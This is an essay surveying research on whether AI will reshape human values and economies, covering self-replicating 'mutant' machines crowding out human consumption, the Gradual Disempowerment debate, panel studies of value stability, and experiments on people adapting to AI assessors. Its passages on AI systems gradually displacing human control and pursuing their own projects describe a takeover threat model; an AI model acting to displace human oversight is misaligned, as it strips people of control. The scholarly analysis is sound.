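*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which the economy stops serving people. AI in the model can produce either a good for people to consume or more copies of itself, and prices would normally keep the two in balance. Ely and Szentes then add "mutant" machines, which tend to multiply faster than one for one, and assume that nobody can perfectly distinguish them from machines that work properly. In every stable equilibrium, the mutants spread until all economic activity consists of AI producing AI and human consumption falls to zero.

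In a much simpler example, 999 ordinary machines each replace themselves once per generation, and one mutant leaves 1.1 copies on average. After 73 generations mutants outnumber ordinary machines, and after 100 they make up 93% of the total. An inspector who found and scrapped a tenth of the mutants in each generation would stop them, because each mutant would then leave only 0.99 copies on average (1.1 × 0.9). In Ely and Szentes's model, prices take the place of the inspector, but they can stop the mutants only if buyers can tell what they are buying. Bowles's rubber traders had a similar problem, which they solved by dealing with sellers they trusted.

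This result is striking because it breaks the first welfare theorem, which holds that under ideal conditions a competitive market leaves no way to make one person better off without making another worse off. But the result, as Hadfield and Koh report it, doesn't require human preferences to change. People can want food and housing as much as before and still get none. The model therefore supports the claim that an economy could stop responding to what people want, but not the claim that people would come to want something else. People going hungry would also have every reason to notice and object.

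### Working for software in 2026

RentAHuman, an online marketplace that opened in February 2026, was an early and very small example of machines buying human work. Its founders built it so that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf, could search people's profiles and hire them for jobs that need a body, such as picking up a parcel. By the site's own count, hundreds of thousands of people signed up within weeks.

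Signing up took a few minutes, but paid work was hard to find. Reece Rogers, a reporter for *Wired*, asked for $20 an hour, cut his rate to $5, and had earned nothing after two days. One job on offer, delivering flowers to the AI company Anthropic, turned out to be publicity for an AI start-up. One reporter's experience in the first weeks doesn't show how much work the site handled later, but it is a better guide to those weeks than the number of profiles.

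The case supports the argument less than it first appears to. The agents were hiring because they still needed people, and a human business that wanted attention was behind the flowers. A profile also doesn't show that someone's preferences have changed. Job seekers on any website list their skills, location and hourly rate in a form that software can search, and most of those who signed up may have been curious or short of money. Stronger evidence would be people choosing their training by what agents hire for, and keeping to that choice when human employers offered better-paid work.

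### Hanson's reply: values drift anyway

The economist Robin Hanson accepts that values can change enormously but denies that AI is special in this respect. *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* argues that cultures now change faster than they did centuries ago, vary less from one another, and face weaker competition, so norms and ideas about status can drift in ways that harm the societies that hold them. Hanson's main example is falling birth rates, which don't depend on AI. If human-level AI or computer copies of human brains arrive, Hanson thinks we should accept changes in their values that are roughly similar in kind and size to those people would have gone through anyway.

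People disagree about how far human nature limits this drift. In Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*, "Katja" suggests that people's practical values change a lot while a core, such as the wish to be happy, stays much the same. She adds that AI could have any values at all, but that humans perhaps couldn't, because they are a particular kind of animal. "Robin" answers that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do, and that humans are very malleable.

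Hanson's reply is a problem for anyone who blames AI for every future change in values. If the importance people give to tradition had been falling by two points a decade before AI and kept falling at the same rate afterwards, AI would have added nothing to the decline. A comparison group would show this, since tradition would be losing importance just as fast among people who don't depend on AI.

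But the reply assumes that human values are not stable, and it shares much with the argument it is meant to answer. Hanson worries that the forces that once removed harmful norms have become weak, and Kulveit and colleagues cite his work on this point. They disagree about what AI would do to those forces. Hanson expects digital minds to compete fiercely, because they could be copied until their wages fell to subsistence, and thinks that this might fix the drift in values. But competition would select for norms that help digital minds survive, and the cultural part of *Gradual Disempowerment* gives some reason to doubt that those norms would also be good for the people living alongside them.

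### Barnett's reply: consumers will still want ordinary things

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, expects human wants to stay much as they are. In *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement* (2023), Barnett argues that if AI systems do what people intend, people will use them mainly to increase their own consumption. Barnett notes that a typical American household in 2019 spent most of its money on things like housing and vehicles, and only 3.1% on gifts and charity. People today are many times richer than their ancestors but still mostly care about themselves, their families and their friends. A later post, *AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces*, adds that companies that ignore their customers lose them to competitors, so customers and regulators will shape AI systems more than developers' values will.

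Barnett was arguing with people who expected well-behaved AI to produce a morally ideal world, but the point also counts against the idea that production will move away from what humans want. It is somewhat persuasive, since people who became rich in the past did not stop wanting houses. The household figures aren't enough to establish it, however, because they come from a single year. They also sort spending by what people bought, and a family could keep spending a third of its income on housing while its reasons for wanting a house changed from security to status.

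The reply also assumes that consumers have money. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), Barnett takes seriously the possibility that AI able to do most human work could push wages below what people need to live on, although two centuries of automation have so far raised wages. The preferences of a person with no wages, savings or government support would not affect what anyone produces. In a comment on the 2023 post, Barnett also grants that AI systems might become consumers.

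Even consumers with money might steer production less well if AI did their shopping. Hadfield and Koh point out that nobody can specify all their preferences to an AI agent, so it will sometimes buy the wrong thing. If there are many buyers and the errors are independent and average out to zero, prices will still reflect what people want. If many agents favour the same marketplace, or a third party manipulates them, prices will also reflect that bias. In one model that Hadfield and Koh describe, such errors lower prices enough to leave consumers better off. But a producer who sees only the orders can't tell whether people's preferences have changed or their AI agents are making the same mistake.

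### Will owners and voters keep control?

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is the most detailed reply to the paper. Davidson writes that if people stop earning wages, the income from AI will go to the owners of capital, who are human. AI systems could invest on their behalf, and if the systems earned wages, governments could tax them. Davidson expects power to become concentrated among a few people. Davidson thinks a world in which all humans lose power, even though their AI systems do what they are asked, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. Robert Wiblin's August 2025 interview with David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, presents the opposite view, that people could lose control even if every AI did exactly as it was told.

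An example shows how much depends on who the owners are. Let total income be 100, with 60 paid in wages and 40 going to capital. Suppose that the less wealthy 90% of people receive 70% of the wages and 30% of the income from capital. (Only the 60% wage share has a real source.)

| Situation | Income of the less wealthy 90% | Income of the wealthiest 10% |
|---|---|---|
| People still earn wages | 42 + 12 = 54 | 46 |
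| All income goes to capital | 30 | 70 |
| All income goes to capital, with half of it taxed and shared equally | 15 + 45 = 60 | 40 |

In all three rows, humans receive everything. In the second, firms would still make more of what the rich want and less of what everyone else wants, even though nobody's preferences had changed. In the third, most people would be better off than they were at the start. Their outcome depends on whether voters can get the tax enacted and keep it in place.

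Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voters can secure a tax that shares out the money from AI. A government funded by taxing its citizens needs them to be productive and cooperative, while one that hands out money from AI has power over the people who receive it. Soldiers and police officers have also been able to refuse orders, and automated forces might not. These points suggest that the tax would be hard to keep, but not that voters would fail to get it. They could still vote during the change, and Davidson thinks a slow process would give them time to react.

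The paper also cites the English landed aristocracy as evidence that ownership is not enough to keep power. The aristocrats started from a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution. Doepke and Zilibotti argued that this happened because landowners had learned to enjoy leisure instead of learning patience. An owner whose AI saved and invested well would not need patience, so the comparison may not fit an AI-run economy well. It fits better if owners have to judge whether the AI is serving them.

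On culture, Davidson argues that AI may supply most of what people read and watch, but that people with money will decide what succeeds. Davidson expects those who fall for harmful content to do visibly badly, and others to copy those who are doing well. This copying could protect people where the harm is quick and obvious. It would work less well against a slow change that affected everyone at once, because there would be no unaffected people to compare with. Kulveit and colleagues note that societies needed decades to become wary of spam, online radicalisation and similar harms, and AI could produce new versions faster than that.

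Davidson then tries to build the best case for the other side, which includes a way values could change that the paper itself barely describes. In this scenario, there are about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and large rewards for anyone who hands more decisions to AI systems that serve people only imperfectly. People like beliefs that make sense of what they do, so those who profit from handing over control might come to think that what happens in twenty years doesn't matter, or that it is fine for AI to spend resources on its own projects. Those who disagreed would start fewer AI companies and own less of the economy each year.

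This is Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance applied to a whole economy, and the effect could begin while humans still owned everything. Researchers could look for it now by tracking what managers think about human control as some firms delegate decisions to AI and others hold back because of cost or regulation.

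## The case that human values are stable

In both Morris's history and Davidson's scenario, people come to value whatever their economy rewards. Some economists doubt this because they think prices, incomes and know-how can explain changes in behavior without any change in tastes. Psychologists and sociologists have a separate reason to doubt it, having asked the same adults the same questions for years and found that most answers change very little.

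### Tastes like the Rocky Mountains

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. The Latin title means that there is no arguing about tastes. People obviously buy different things, but in this theory they don't want most goods for their own sake. They combine goods with time and know-how to produce what they really want, such as health, prestige or the enjoyment of music, which Stigler and Becker call commodities. A household chooses the commodities *Z*₁ to *Z*ₘ that make the following as large as possible:

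*U* = *U*(*Z*₁, ..., *Z*ₘ)

It produces each commodity according to

*Z*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(*X*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ, *S*, *Y*ᵢ)

Here *X*ᵢ is the goods it buys for the purpose, *t*ᵢ is the time it spends, *S* is its members' skills and other human capital, and *Y*ᵢ is everything else that matters. The function *U* represents tastes and never changes. Nobody sells commodities, so each has only a "shadow price", the money and time the household needs to produce a little more of it.

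Take someone who hears a lot of good music and comes to want more of it. The economist Alfred Marshall thought that the listener's taste had changed. Stigler and Becker answer that listening builds up "consumption capital", a kind of skill that lets the listener get more enjoyment from each hour. The shadow price of enjoyment therefore falls, and the listener buys more. An hour of listening is also an investment in later hours, which makes it cheaper still. If *w* is the value of an hour, *MP* the enjoyment that one more hour produces, and *A* the value of the time that today's enjoyment will save later, the shadow price is

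π = *w*/*MP* − *A*

The same reasoning can explain a growing reliance on AI. Suppose the translator often has to write formal letters to officials and values her time at one yuan a minute (an invented figure).

| Letter | Minutes unaided | Minutes with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 60 | 70 |
| 10th | 65 | 50 |
| 30th | 75 | 30 |

The chatbot is slower at first, but if practising on the first letter will save her 25 minutes on later ones, the shadow price of that letter is 70 − 25 = 45 yuan, which is less than the 60 yuan it would cost her to write it unaided. Writing unaided would keep her in practice too, but that is worth little if she expects always to have the chatbot. By the thirtieth letter she is quick with the chatbot and slow without it. If it then disappeared, a letter would cost her 75 yuan instead of the original 60, and she would probably write fewer than she did before she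 used AI. *U* would be unchanged, though she might seem to have lost interest in writing letters.

### When use makes later use more expensive

Stigler and Becker call music a beneficial addiction. In a harmful addiction, such as to heroin, consumption uses up capital, so the same dose produces less euphoria next time.

Some uses of AI may work like this. A student might at first solve ten problems in an hour with a chatbot. Relying on it weakens the student's grasp of the subject, and a month later the student can solve only eight in an hour, so each problem takes 25% more time. If the student then solves nine, use of the chatbot rises to 1.125 hours even though the student gets less done. If the student settles for seven, use falls to 0.875 hours. Dependence therefore grows only if the student needs the answers badly enough. Stigler and Becker point out that this reverses the usual account,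 in which addiction makes people insensitive to price.

It also predicts that when the price of an addictive good rises, people will cut back a lot if the addiction is beneficial and only a little if it is harmful. An AI company that raised its subscription fee would provide a rough test, though employees who have to use the product for work might also keep paying.

"Harmful" here means only that consumption reduces later capital. By this theory, someone who foresaw that effect and consumed anyway would be worse off if somebody stopped them.

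### Habits, fashions and the young

Habit has a similar explanation. Comparing tools takes time, so it makes sense to choose one and keep it for a while. Let *C* be the cost of a thorough comparison, *p* the cost of doing a task with the best tool, and δ the rate at which the choice goes out of date with each task. Stigler and Becker's model for shoppers then says to compare again after about

√(2*C* / (δ × *p*))

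tasks. If *C* is 8 yuan, *p* is 4 yuan and δ is 1%, that is every 20 tasks, and if a comparison costs 32 yuan it is every 40. A translator who keeps using a machine for some time after her old rate returns may simply not have got round to checking. Behaviour that outlasts its incentive for a few weeks is therefore weak evidence that a preference has changed.

Stigler and Becker think that even in fashion, which looks like a harder case, people are seeking distinction, and its supply is limited. When others get ahead by adopting something new, everyone else loses standing and has to work harder to regain it. A translator might likewise start using AI to keep up with colleagues who have all begun to deliver overnight, without liking AI any more than before.

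They also explain why young people respond more to a lasting change in their environment. Older people have spent decades acquiring skills suited to the old environment, and have fewer years left to benefit from new ones. If workers in their twenties adopt AI much faster than workers in their fifties, it doesn't follow that the young have different values or more flexible characters.

### A theory that can fit anything

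The obvious objection is that no observation could refute this claim. In ordinary speech, someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year has changed tastes. An article in Mises Daily objects that Stigler and Becker rule out such changes by definition when they call them changes in consumption capital. Before the *American Economic Review* published their paper, one of its editors had made a similar point to them. The editor liked the section on advertising, which argues that advertisements change what people know, or think they know, about a product but not their tastes. But the sections on addiction, habits and fads did not seem to the editor to produce any hypothesis that evidence could refute.

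Stigler and Becker concede that nobody can prove their thesis directly, and even call it trivial, since it only means applying economists' usual logic as far as it will go. They ask readers to judge it by its results. By that standard, it explains the translator's case well. Her pay has fallen by more than half, which is the main reason for what she did, and anyone who had gone straight to her values would have missed it. The thesis would do worse if she still picked the machine draft after researchers had ruled out pay, beliefs and skill, because economists would then have to explain her choice by some other capital that nobody has measured.

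There is also a technical problem with shadow prices. When someone who loves translating spends an hour doing it unaided, she produces both a translation and an hour's enjoyment. How much of the hour should be counted towards each depends on how much she wants each of them. The shadow prices then partly reflect her tastes, so they can't be used to show that tastes play no part in her choice.

Becker later widened the theory in *Accounting for Tastes* (1996). Satisfaction now depends on the goods a person consumes, *x*, and on two kinds of capital:

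*u*(*x*, *P*, *S*)

Personal capital, *P*, includes the past consumption and experiences that affect what a person enjoys now. Social capital, now written *S*, includes the influence of other people in the person's circle. The function *u* stays fixed, but the person's ranking of actual goods can change when *P* or *S* changes.

This makes the theory more believable and much less opposed to Bowles. Months of checking drafts could lower the translator's *P*, and her colleagues' example could change her *S*. Together, these changes could move *m*, the pay she would give up to do her own translating, from 20 yuan an hour to −50. Becker would say her underlying preferences are stable, while Bowles would say her job has changed her preferences, and Bowles is right in the ordinary sense of the word. But they could agree on everything she will do, including whether she will go back to translating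 when the old rate returns. To find out whether people's values are stable, we have to ask the same people more than once.

### Keeping one's place is different from staying put

When psychologists call values stable, they often mean that people keep their rank relative to one another. Suppose four people score 3.0, 3.5, 4.0 and 5.0 for the importance of security, and ten years later each score is one point higher. Everyone has kept their place, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is 1. Yet all four now care much more about security, so the scores show rank-order stability but not mean-level stability, which requires the average to stay the same. The reverse can also happen, if some people's scores rise and others' fall in a way that changes the order but not the average.

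If AI reached everybody at once, it could move everyone's values in the same direction without lowering the rank-order figures, because those only measure whether people keep their positions relative to one another.

Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, measured both how well people kept their rank order on each value and how the group's averages changed. They gave a Schwartz questionnaire to 270 people aged 20 to 28, and repeated it four and eight years later. The rank-order correlation, averaged over the ten values, was 0.69 for the first four years and 0.77 for the next four. With a correlation of 0.69, someone who began one standard deviation above the average would typically be 0.69 standard deviations above it four years later. Some of that drop is real change and some is measurement error. On average, conservation,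 self-transcendence and power became more important to the group, achievement became less important, and openness to change stayed level.

Each person's ordering of the ten values also stayed reasonably stable. For three quarters of the group, the correlation between the earlier and later orderings was above 0.45 in the first period and above 0.61 in the second. Correlations of this size still allow a fair amount of reordering, and the participants were at an age when many people start jobs and families.

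Larger studies have also found that values are stable. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years and found their priorities highly stable. The exception was conservation values among women, which were most stable at about age 50 and less so afterwards. Schuster and colleagues' review, *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, covers 19 publications on 25 groups of adults. Rank-order stability was moderate to high, even among people who went through potentially life-changing events. The changes that did occur were small and seldom the ones that theory predicted. The review also mentions early experiments in which researchers deliberately changed people's values.

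Three years may be too short to notice a slow change. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, by Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, used two German panels (surveys that return to the same people). One followed 1,209 peace activists and sympathisers over 18 years, and the other followed 19,566 members of the general population over 26 years. In both, values kept changing until about age 40. People came to care more about others, security and tradition, and less about success and power. The larger panel used an older questionnaire that only roughly matches Schwartz's categories, but the result is more convincing because two such different groups agree.

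### Do changed answers stay changed?

A person who gives a new answer may have changed their mind, or may have had a bad day. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, found a way to separate these possibilities with only three interviews. Suppose someone answers 2 in the first interview and 4 in the second. If people update their views for good, the best guess for the third answer is 4. If they have a settled disposition and wobble around it, the best guess is the average, 3. Kiley and Vaisey therefore predict the third answer from the other two:

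*y*₃ = α + β × [φ × *y*₂ + (1 − φ) × *y*₁]

The number φ is 0.5 if both earlier answers are equally informative, as they should be if dispositions are settled, and rises towards 1 the more people's changes last. β measures how predictable the answers are overall.

They applied this to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, which interviewed people three times over four years between 2006 and 2014. On 75 of the questions, about 40%, they found no sign of lasting change. On most of the others, less than 1% of people seemed to have changed their views lastingly. For example, 2,259 people said in all three interviews whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Between the first two interviews, 257 of them changed their answer. If all these changes were temporary, about half of the 257, or 129, should have given the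 new answer again in the third interview. 147 did, which suggests that only about 18 people had really changed their minds.

The exceptions include all six questions about gay rights, which showed lasting change in years when leading politicians were also changing their positions. Lasting change was also more common in behavior than in private opinions. Someone who starts going to church makes friends there, and someone who buys a gun still has it afterwards. Using AI at work is more like these behaviors than like a private opinion, since the software is on the computer and colleagues expect the faster pace. Kiley and Vaisey's results therefore suggest that the habit would probably last without changing the user's view of what matters in life.

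In their method, if everyone moves the same distance in the same direction, the change appears in α and doesn't affect φ. A low φ therefore can't rule out a shift across the whole population, just as stable rankings can't rule out a change in the average.

Lersch's *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) looked for slower change in longer panels. For 297 of 428 measures, the best-fitting model was one in which each person follows a steady trend. But on average, people moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years.

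In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues analyzed answers to 609 questions from seven panel surveys in Australia, Germany, Britain, Switzerland and the United States. They set aside random fluctuation and divided the remaining variation into stable differences between people and change within them. Change accounted for 9.4% of that variation for the median question and no more than 26% for any question. Its share was highest for matters like confidence in particular leaders, satisfaction with life and personal finances, and very low for gender roles and religious identity.

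This may be the best evidence for the stable view. Unlike φ, the measure counts a steady trend that everyone shares. The panels together run from 1968 to 2021, which covers the arrival of home computers, the internet and smartphones. People's answers still changed little compared with how much people differed at the start. On more than 80% of the questions, change accounted for less of the variation among American college graduates than among other Americans. If that holds for AI, the professionals who use it most might be the least likely to change.

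There are two reasons for caution. A "stable difference" is any difference that already existed when the panel began, so for a person who joined at 60 it includes the effects of 40 years of adult experience. Also, Edelmann and colleagues didn't compare people who depended on a technology with people who didn't, so a large effect on a small group of heavy users could easily disappear in the average.

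### Countries have moved, and moved apart

Whole societies change substantially even if individual adults change little. In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage, and three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question.

Such changes can be uneven across countries. The World Values Survey has asked representative samples in dozens of countries the same questions since 1981, and by 2022 answers in the 76 countries with repeated surveys had grown further apart on 27 of 40 questions. Differences over whether homosexuality can be justified had more than doubled, and those over euthanasia, prostitution and the importance of obedience in children had also widened. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality for a child fell from 39% in the country's first survey to 18% in its most recent, while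 in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%. The divergence has slowed since the early decades.

These results are evidence against the idea that values never change, but also against a simple version of Morris's theory. Income per person in both Hong Kong and Canada rose from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada over that period, and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Both moved in the direction Morris would expect, but the gap between them grew by half. If AI changed how every country produced things, the countries' values would not necessarily converge.

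Most of these questions are about particular moral judgments, which are narrower than values in Schwartz's sense. *Longitudinal analysis of the relation between changes in human values* (2025) found that, in a Dutch panel, values generally seemed to influence attitudes more than the reverse, although both effects were small. People in a country could therefore change their views on divorce without much change in how highly they rank security or care for others.

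### Change through the young

The World Values Survey questions new people each time, so a country's average can change without anybody changing their mind. Suppose a population has equal numbers of adults of every age from 18 to 77, and 70% of the older half and 10% of the younger half support a ban on interracial marriage, which makes 40% overall. Thirty years later, the older half has died. If none of the new adults support the ban and nobody else has changed their view, support has fallen to 5%.

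Kiley and Vaisey think that much cultural change happens this way. They contrast gay marriage, on which many Americans changed their minds, with marijuana legalisation, on which opinion shifted mainly because younger people replaced older ones. This replacement changes average values more slowly when the generations differ less. In the same imaginary population, a sixth of the adults are replaced in ten years. If AI made new adults differ from the departing ones by 0.3 standard deviations on some value, the average would move by only 0.05 standard deviations in that time.

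There is good reason to think that the values of children and adolescents are more open to change, but the evidence that younger adults change more than older ones is weaker. Smallenbroek and colleagues note that studies of children find that their values shift within a few months to two years. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues (2026) followed 465 high-school students from age 15 to 18 and found that power over others and protecting nature became more important to them. Among adults, Kiley and Vaisey found some lasting change on 108 questions, but only 22 of these showed a consistent difference by age. On most of those 22, people under about 30 changed more, and on some, such as whether most people can be trusted, only they changed. On eight questions, older people changed more.

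Researchers also disagree about how much generations differ once age is taken into account. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people for 12 years and found clear differences between generations. Individuals' values also changed, most of all among Millennials. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (2024) used the same panel, with 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 over 11 years, and found few differences between generations, though individuals' values changed until late in life. Such disagreements are hard to avoid because a person's age is the current year minus the year of birth. If 30-year-olds in 2035 care less about achievement than 50-year-olds do, it could be because they are younger or because they grew up with AI. Comparing them with people who were 30 in 2015 removes the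 effect of age but adds the effects of everything else that happened in those twenty years.

Human values could therefore change greatly through children even if adults' values stay stable. A child who was 10 when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 will turn 20 in 2032. Until then, surveys of adults could keep finding stable values, and we could not learn from them whether AI was shaping the next generation.

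When that generation does behave differently, Stigler and Becker's theory can explain this by the fact that young people have more years to benefit from learning to use AI. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing 55-year-olds who plan to retire next year with 55-year-olds who expect to work until 70. If having more working years ahead makes people adapt, the second group's uptake of AI should be much closer to that of their younger colleagues. If both groups hold back equally, the young probably differ for some other reason, and it would be worth testing whether their values are part of it.

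## Does behaviour changed for an AI system outlast the incentive?

Rewards can change people's behaviour a great deal while surveys still find their values stable. Both sides accept that people will act differently for an AI system that scores, hires or pays them, but they disagree about whether people go back to their old behaviour once the system is gone. Three of the experiments below tested people again after the incentive had changed or disappeared, and people went back to their old behaviour in only one of them.

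### The arithmetic of adapting to a score

The formal account of strategic adaptation comes from computer science, where Hardt and colleagues' *Strategic Classification* (2015) describes a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury first publishes a rule *f* that sorts people, for example into applicants to interview and applicants to reject. The Contestant sees the rule and can change its features from *x* to *x*′ at a cost *c*(*x*, *x*′). *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) restates the Jury's goal as giving people, after they have changed, the label they deserved before, so the model treats the change as a disguise.

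*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) writes the reward for a good result as γ. People then choose the *x*′ that makes γ*f*(*x*′) − *c*(*x*, *x*′) as large as possible, so they change only if

γ × [*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)] > *c*(*x*, *x*′)

Suppose an agency's software gives a bonus of 60 yuan per job to translators whose sentences average 25 characters or fewer. Left to herself, our translator averages 40. Each character she cuts from the average costs her 3 yuan, partly in time and partly because she dislikes the result. Getting down to 25 therefore costs 45 yuan, and she does it because she is still 15 yuan better off. If the software demanded 15 characters, the cost would be 75 yuan and she would write as she always had. (All of these numbers are invented.)

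When the agency drops the software, short sentences still cost her 45 yuan a job but no longer earn her anything, so the model predicts that she will return to 40 characters immediately. Her dislike of short sentences is part of *c*, which has not changed. If she still averaged 25 characters a year later, the cause would be something the model leaves out.

Changed behaviour can outlast the incentive without a change in preference. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who can either game a score or get better at what it is meant to measure. If improving is easy, people do it before gaming becomes worthwhile. If it is moderately hard, it takes too much effort for those far below the passing score, and if it is very hard, everyone who responds games the score instead. A translator who learned to write more clearly would keep that ability after the bonus ended.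 She might keep using it because writing clearly had become easy, even though she wanted the same things from her work as before.

The standard model also assumes that people know the rule exactly. Citing research by Björkegren and colleagues, *Alternative Microfoundations* points out that people sometimes put effort into changing their behaviour in the wrong direction. For *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), researchers built a smartphone app in Kenya that recorded how people used their phones and paid them according to the data. Scoring rules that allowed for manipulation did substantially better than ordinary machine learning, which suggests that people changed their behaviour enough to affect the results. The paper also cites a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which one of the top five reasons people gave for saving in digital accounts was to qualify for a larger loan. Under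 the model, someone who saves only for that reason will stop when lenders no longer consider savings, but by then she may have found that she likes having them.

### Describing oneself to an AI assessor

People present themselves as more analytical when they think an AI, rather than a human, will judge them. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, found this in 12 studies with 13,342 participants. In a field pilot, they advertised two openings for an event planner on the freelancing platform Upwork. The ads differed only in whether an AI or a human would assess applications. The 278 applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical), and averaged 4.41 for the AI and 4.02 for the human. This result is weak on its own because the platform did not allow proper random assignment and the difference was barely statistically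 significant (*p* = 0.042).

Study 1 did use random assignment. It asked 513 people to imagine applying to a college that would assess how they approached a task. Those who expected an AI assessor agreed more with statements about working things out logically (6.00 against 5.59 on a 7-point scale) and less with statements about going by feeling (4.20 against 4.82). They also thought the AI would emphasise analytical traits more than a human would, and this belief statistically accounted for about 0.30 of the 0.41-point difference in analytical approach.

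Goergen and colleagues then tried changing what participants believed about the algorithm. Participants ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, in a task that decided who could join a real research pool. They again ranked the analytical attributes higher when assessed by an algorithm than when assessed by a person. But the difference disappeared when participants first wrote down why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong. When they instead wrote down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition, they presented themselves as slightly less analytical to the algorithm than to a person. A short writing exercise seems unlikely to reverse a change in preference, but it could easily change what people thought would get them selected.

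Study 3 comes closest to removing the AI. At the first stage, some participants described their approach to tasks for an AI assessor, some for a human assessor, and some with no mention of assessment. At least four days later, 1,138 of them returned, and the researchers randomly assigned each to an AI or a human assessor. Among those who completed both stages, the average analytical score at the first stage was 5.42 with no assessor, 5.60 with a human and 5.85 with an AI. People adjusted their answers for a human too, but less than half as much as for an AI.

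The participants who switched assessors averaged 6.00 for the AI and 5.52 for the human, and the size of the change did not differ significantly by which assessor came first. If a single AI assessment had made people more analytical, or made them like to think of themselves as analytical, those who met the AI first should have changed less when they switched to the human. Instead, their answers changed with the assessor, as expected if they were adapting strategically.

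This finding is limited because everyone faced an assessor at the second stage, so the experiment didn't test how people who had described themselves to an AI would describe themselves with no one judging. It also exposed people to AI assessment only once, through a questionnaire, which is very different from having an app score a courier's every delivery for five years. The University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025) quotes de Bellis as saying, "We become what we believe AI wants to see". In the experiments, people presented themselves that way, but Study 3 is evidence against the stronger claim that they become that way, at least after one assessment.

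Even so, a temporary act can have lasting results. If an employer accepted only candidates who scored above 6, 27% of the participants in Study 3 would get the job if an AI assessed them but not if a human did. An employer who used AI assessment for ten years and then dropped it would still have the staff it had hired, even if those people had behaved differently only during the assessment. In the study's exploratory measures, people assessed by an AI also gave less weight to ethical and social considerations in approaching tasks. This is closer to a value in Schwartz's sense than an analytical style is, and it would be worth knowing whether people who got a job with such answers went on to work that way.

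### Teaching an AI to be fair

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people tend to reject offers below about 30% of the total.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had 213 people respond to 24 proposals for dividing $10, half of them supposedly from an AI and half from other participants, with offers ranging from $1 to $6. The researchers told about half of the responders that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. These responders rejected more of the offers of $3 or less than the control group (*p* = 0.01), but responded no differently to higher offers.

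Responders might have rejected low offers because it was worth giving up a little money to get better offers later. At the end, the experimenters picked one round at random and paid 5% of what the responder had earned in it. Rejecting $3 therefore cost 15 cents if that round was picked, or about 0.6 cents on average. In the later session the rate would rise to 15%, so an AI that had learned to offer $5 instead of $3 would earn the responder an extra 30 cents in the round that was picked.

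A second experiment, with more than 300 people, made this explanation unlikely. It added a group who knew that only other participants would face the AI they trained. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people training an AI for themselves, and both groups did so more often than the control group (*p* < 0.001). *TRIADS-funded group studies how AI changes human behavior*, an article from the researchers' university, WashU, describes another version in which nobody in the study would face the AI, with similar results. But rejecting an unfair offer cost participants very little money in the 2023 experiments, and Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might have been less principled with more at stake.

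*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people, that tested whether the changed behaviour persists. After the first session, participants were invited to play again and told that their responses would not train an AI. Those who had trained an AI in the first session kept up their changed behaviour. Treiman and colleagues conclude that it had become a habit.

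A habit is a response that a familiar situation triggers whether or not it still serves its purpose. Habit could explain the result, since participants returned to the same game, but a session in the 2023 experiments lasted about six minutes, which is little time to form one. Participants may instead have wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices, or decided during the training that the point of the game was to refuse bad offers. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool says the experiment may have brought out people's natural tendency to reject offers that seem unfair. The researchers had not asked participants about their motives.

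Another possibility is that the participants came to care more about fairness. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning* describes an ultimatum game in which people respond to offers, learn about someone else's preferences, and then respond to offers again. As its title indicates, people can acquire a dislike of unequal splits this way. Every offer before and after the learning comes from a different proposer, so a grudge against one of them can't explain the result. Participants might have taught themselves a similar dislike by training an AI.

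A different game could help decide between these explanations. In the dictator game, one player divides the money and the other cannot reject the split, so a habit of rejecting low offers would have no effect. If people who had trained an AI also gave away more money as dictators, and still did so months later, what they wanted would probably have changed. If they divided the money like everyone else, habit would be the better explanation.

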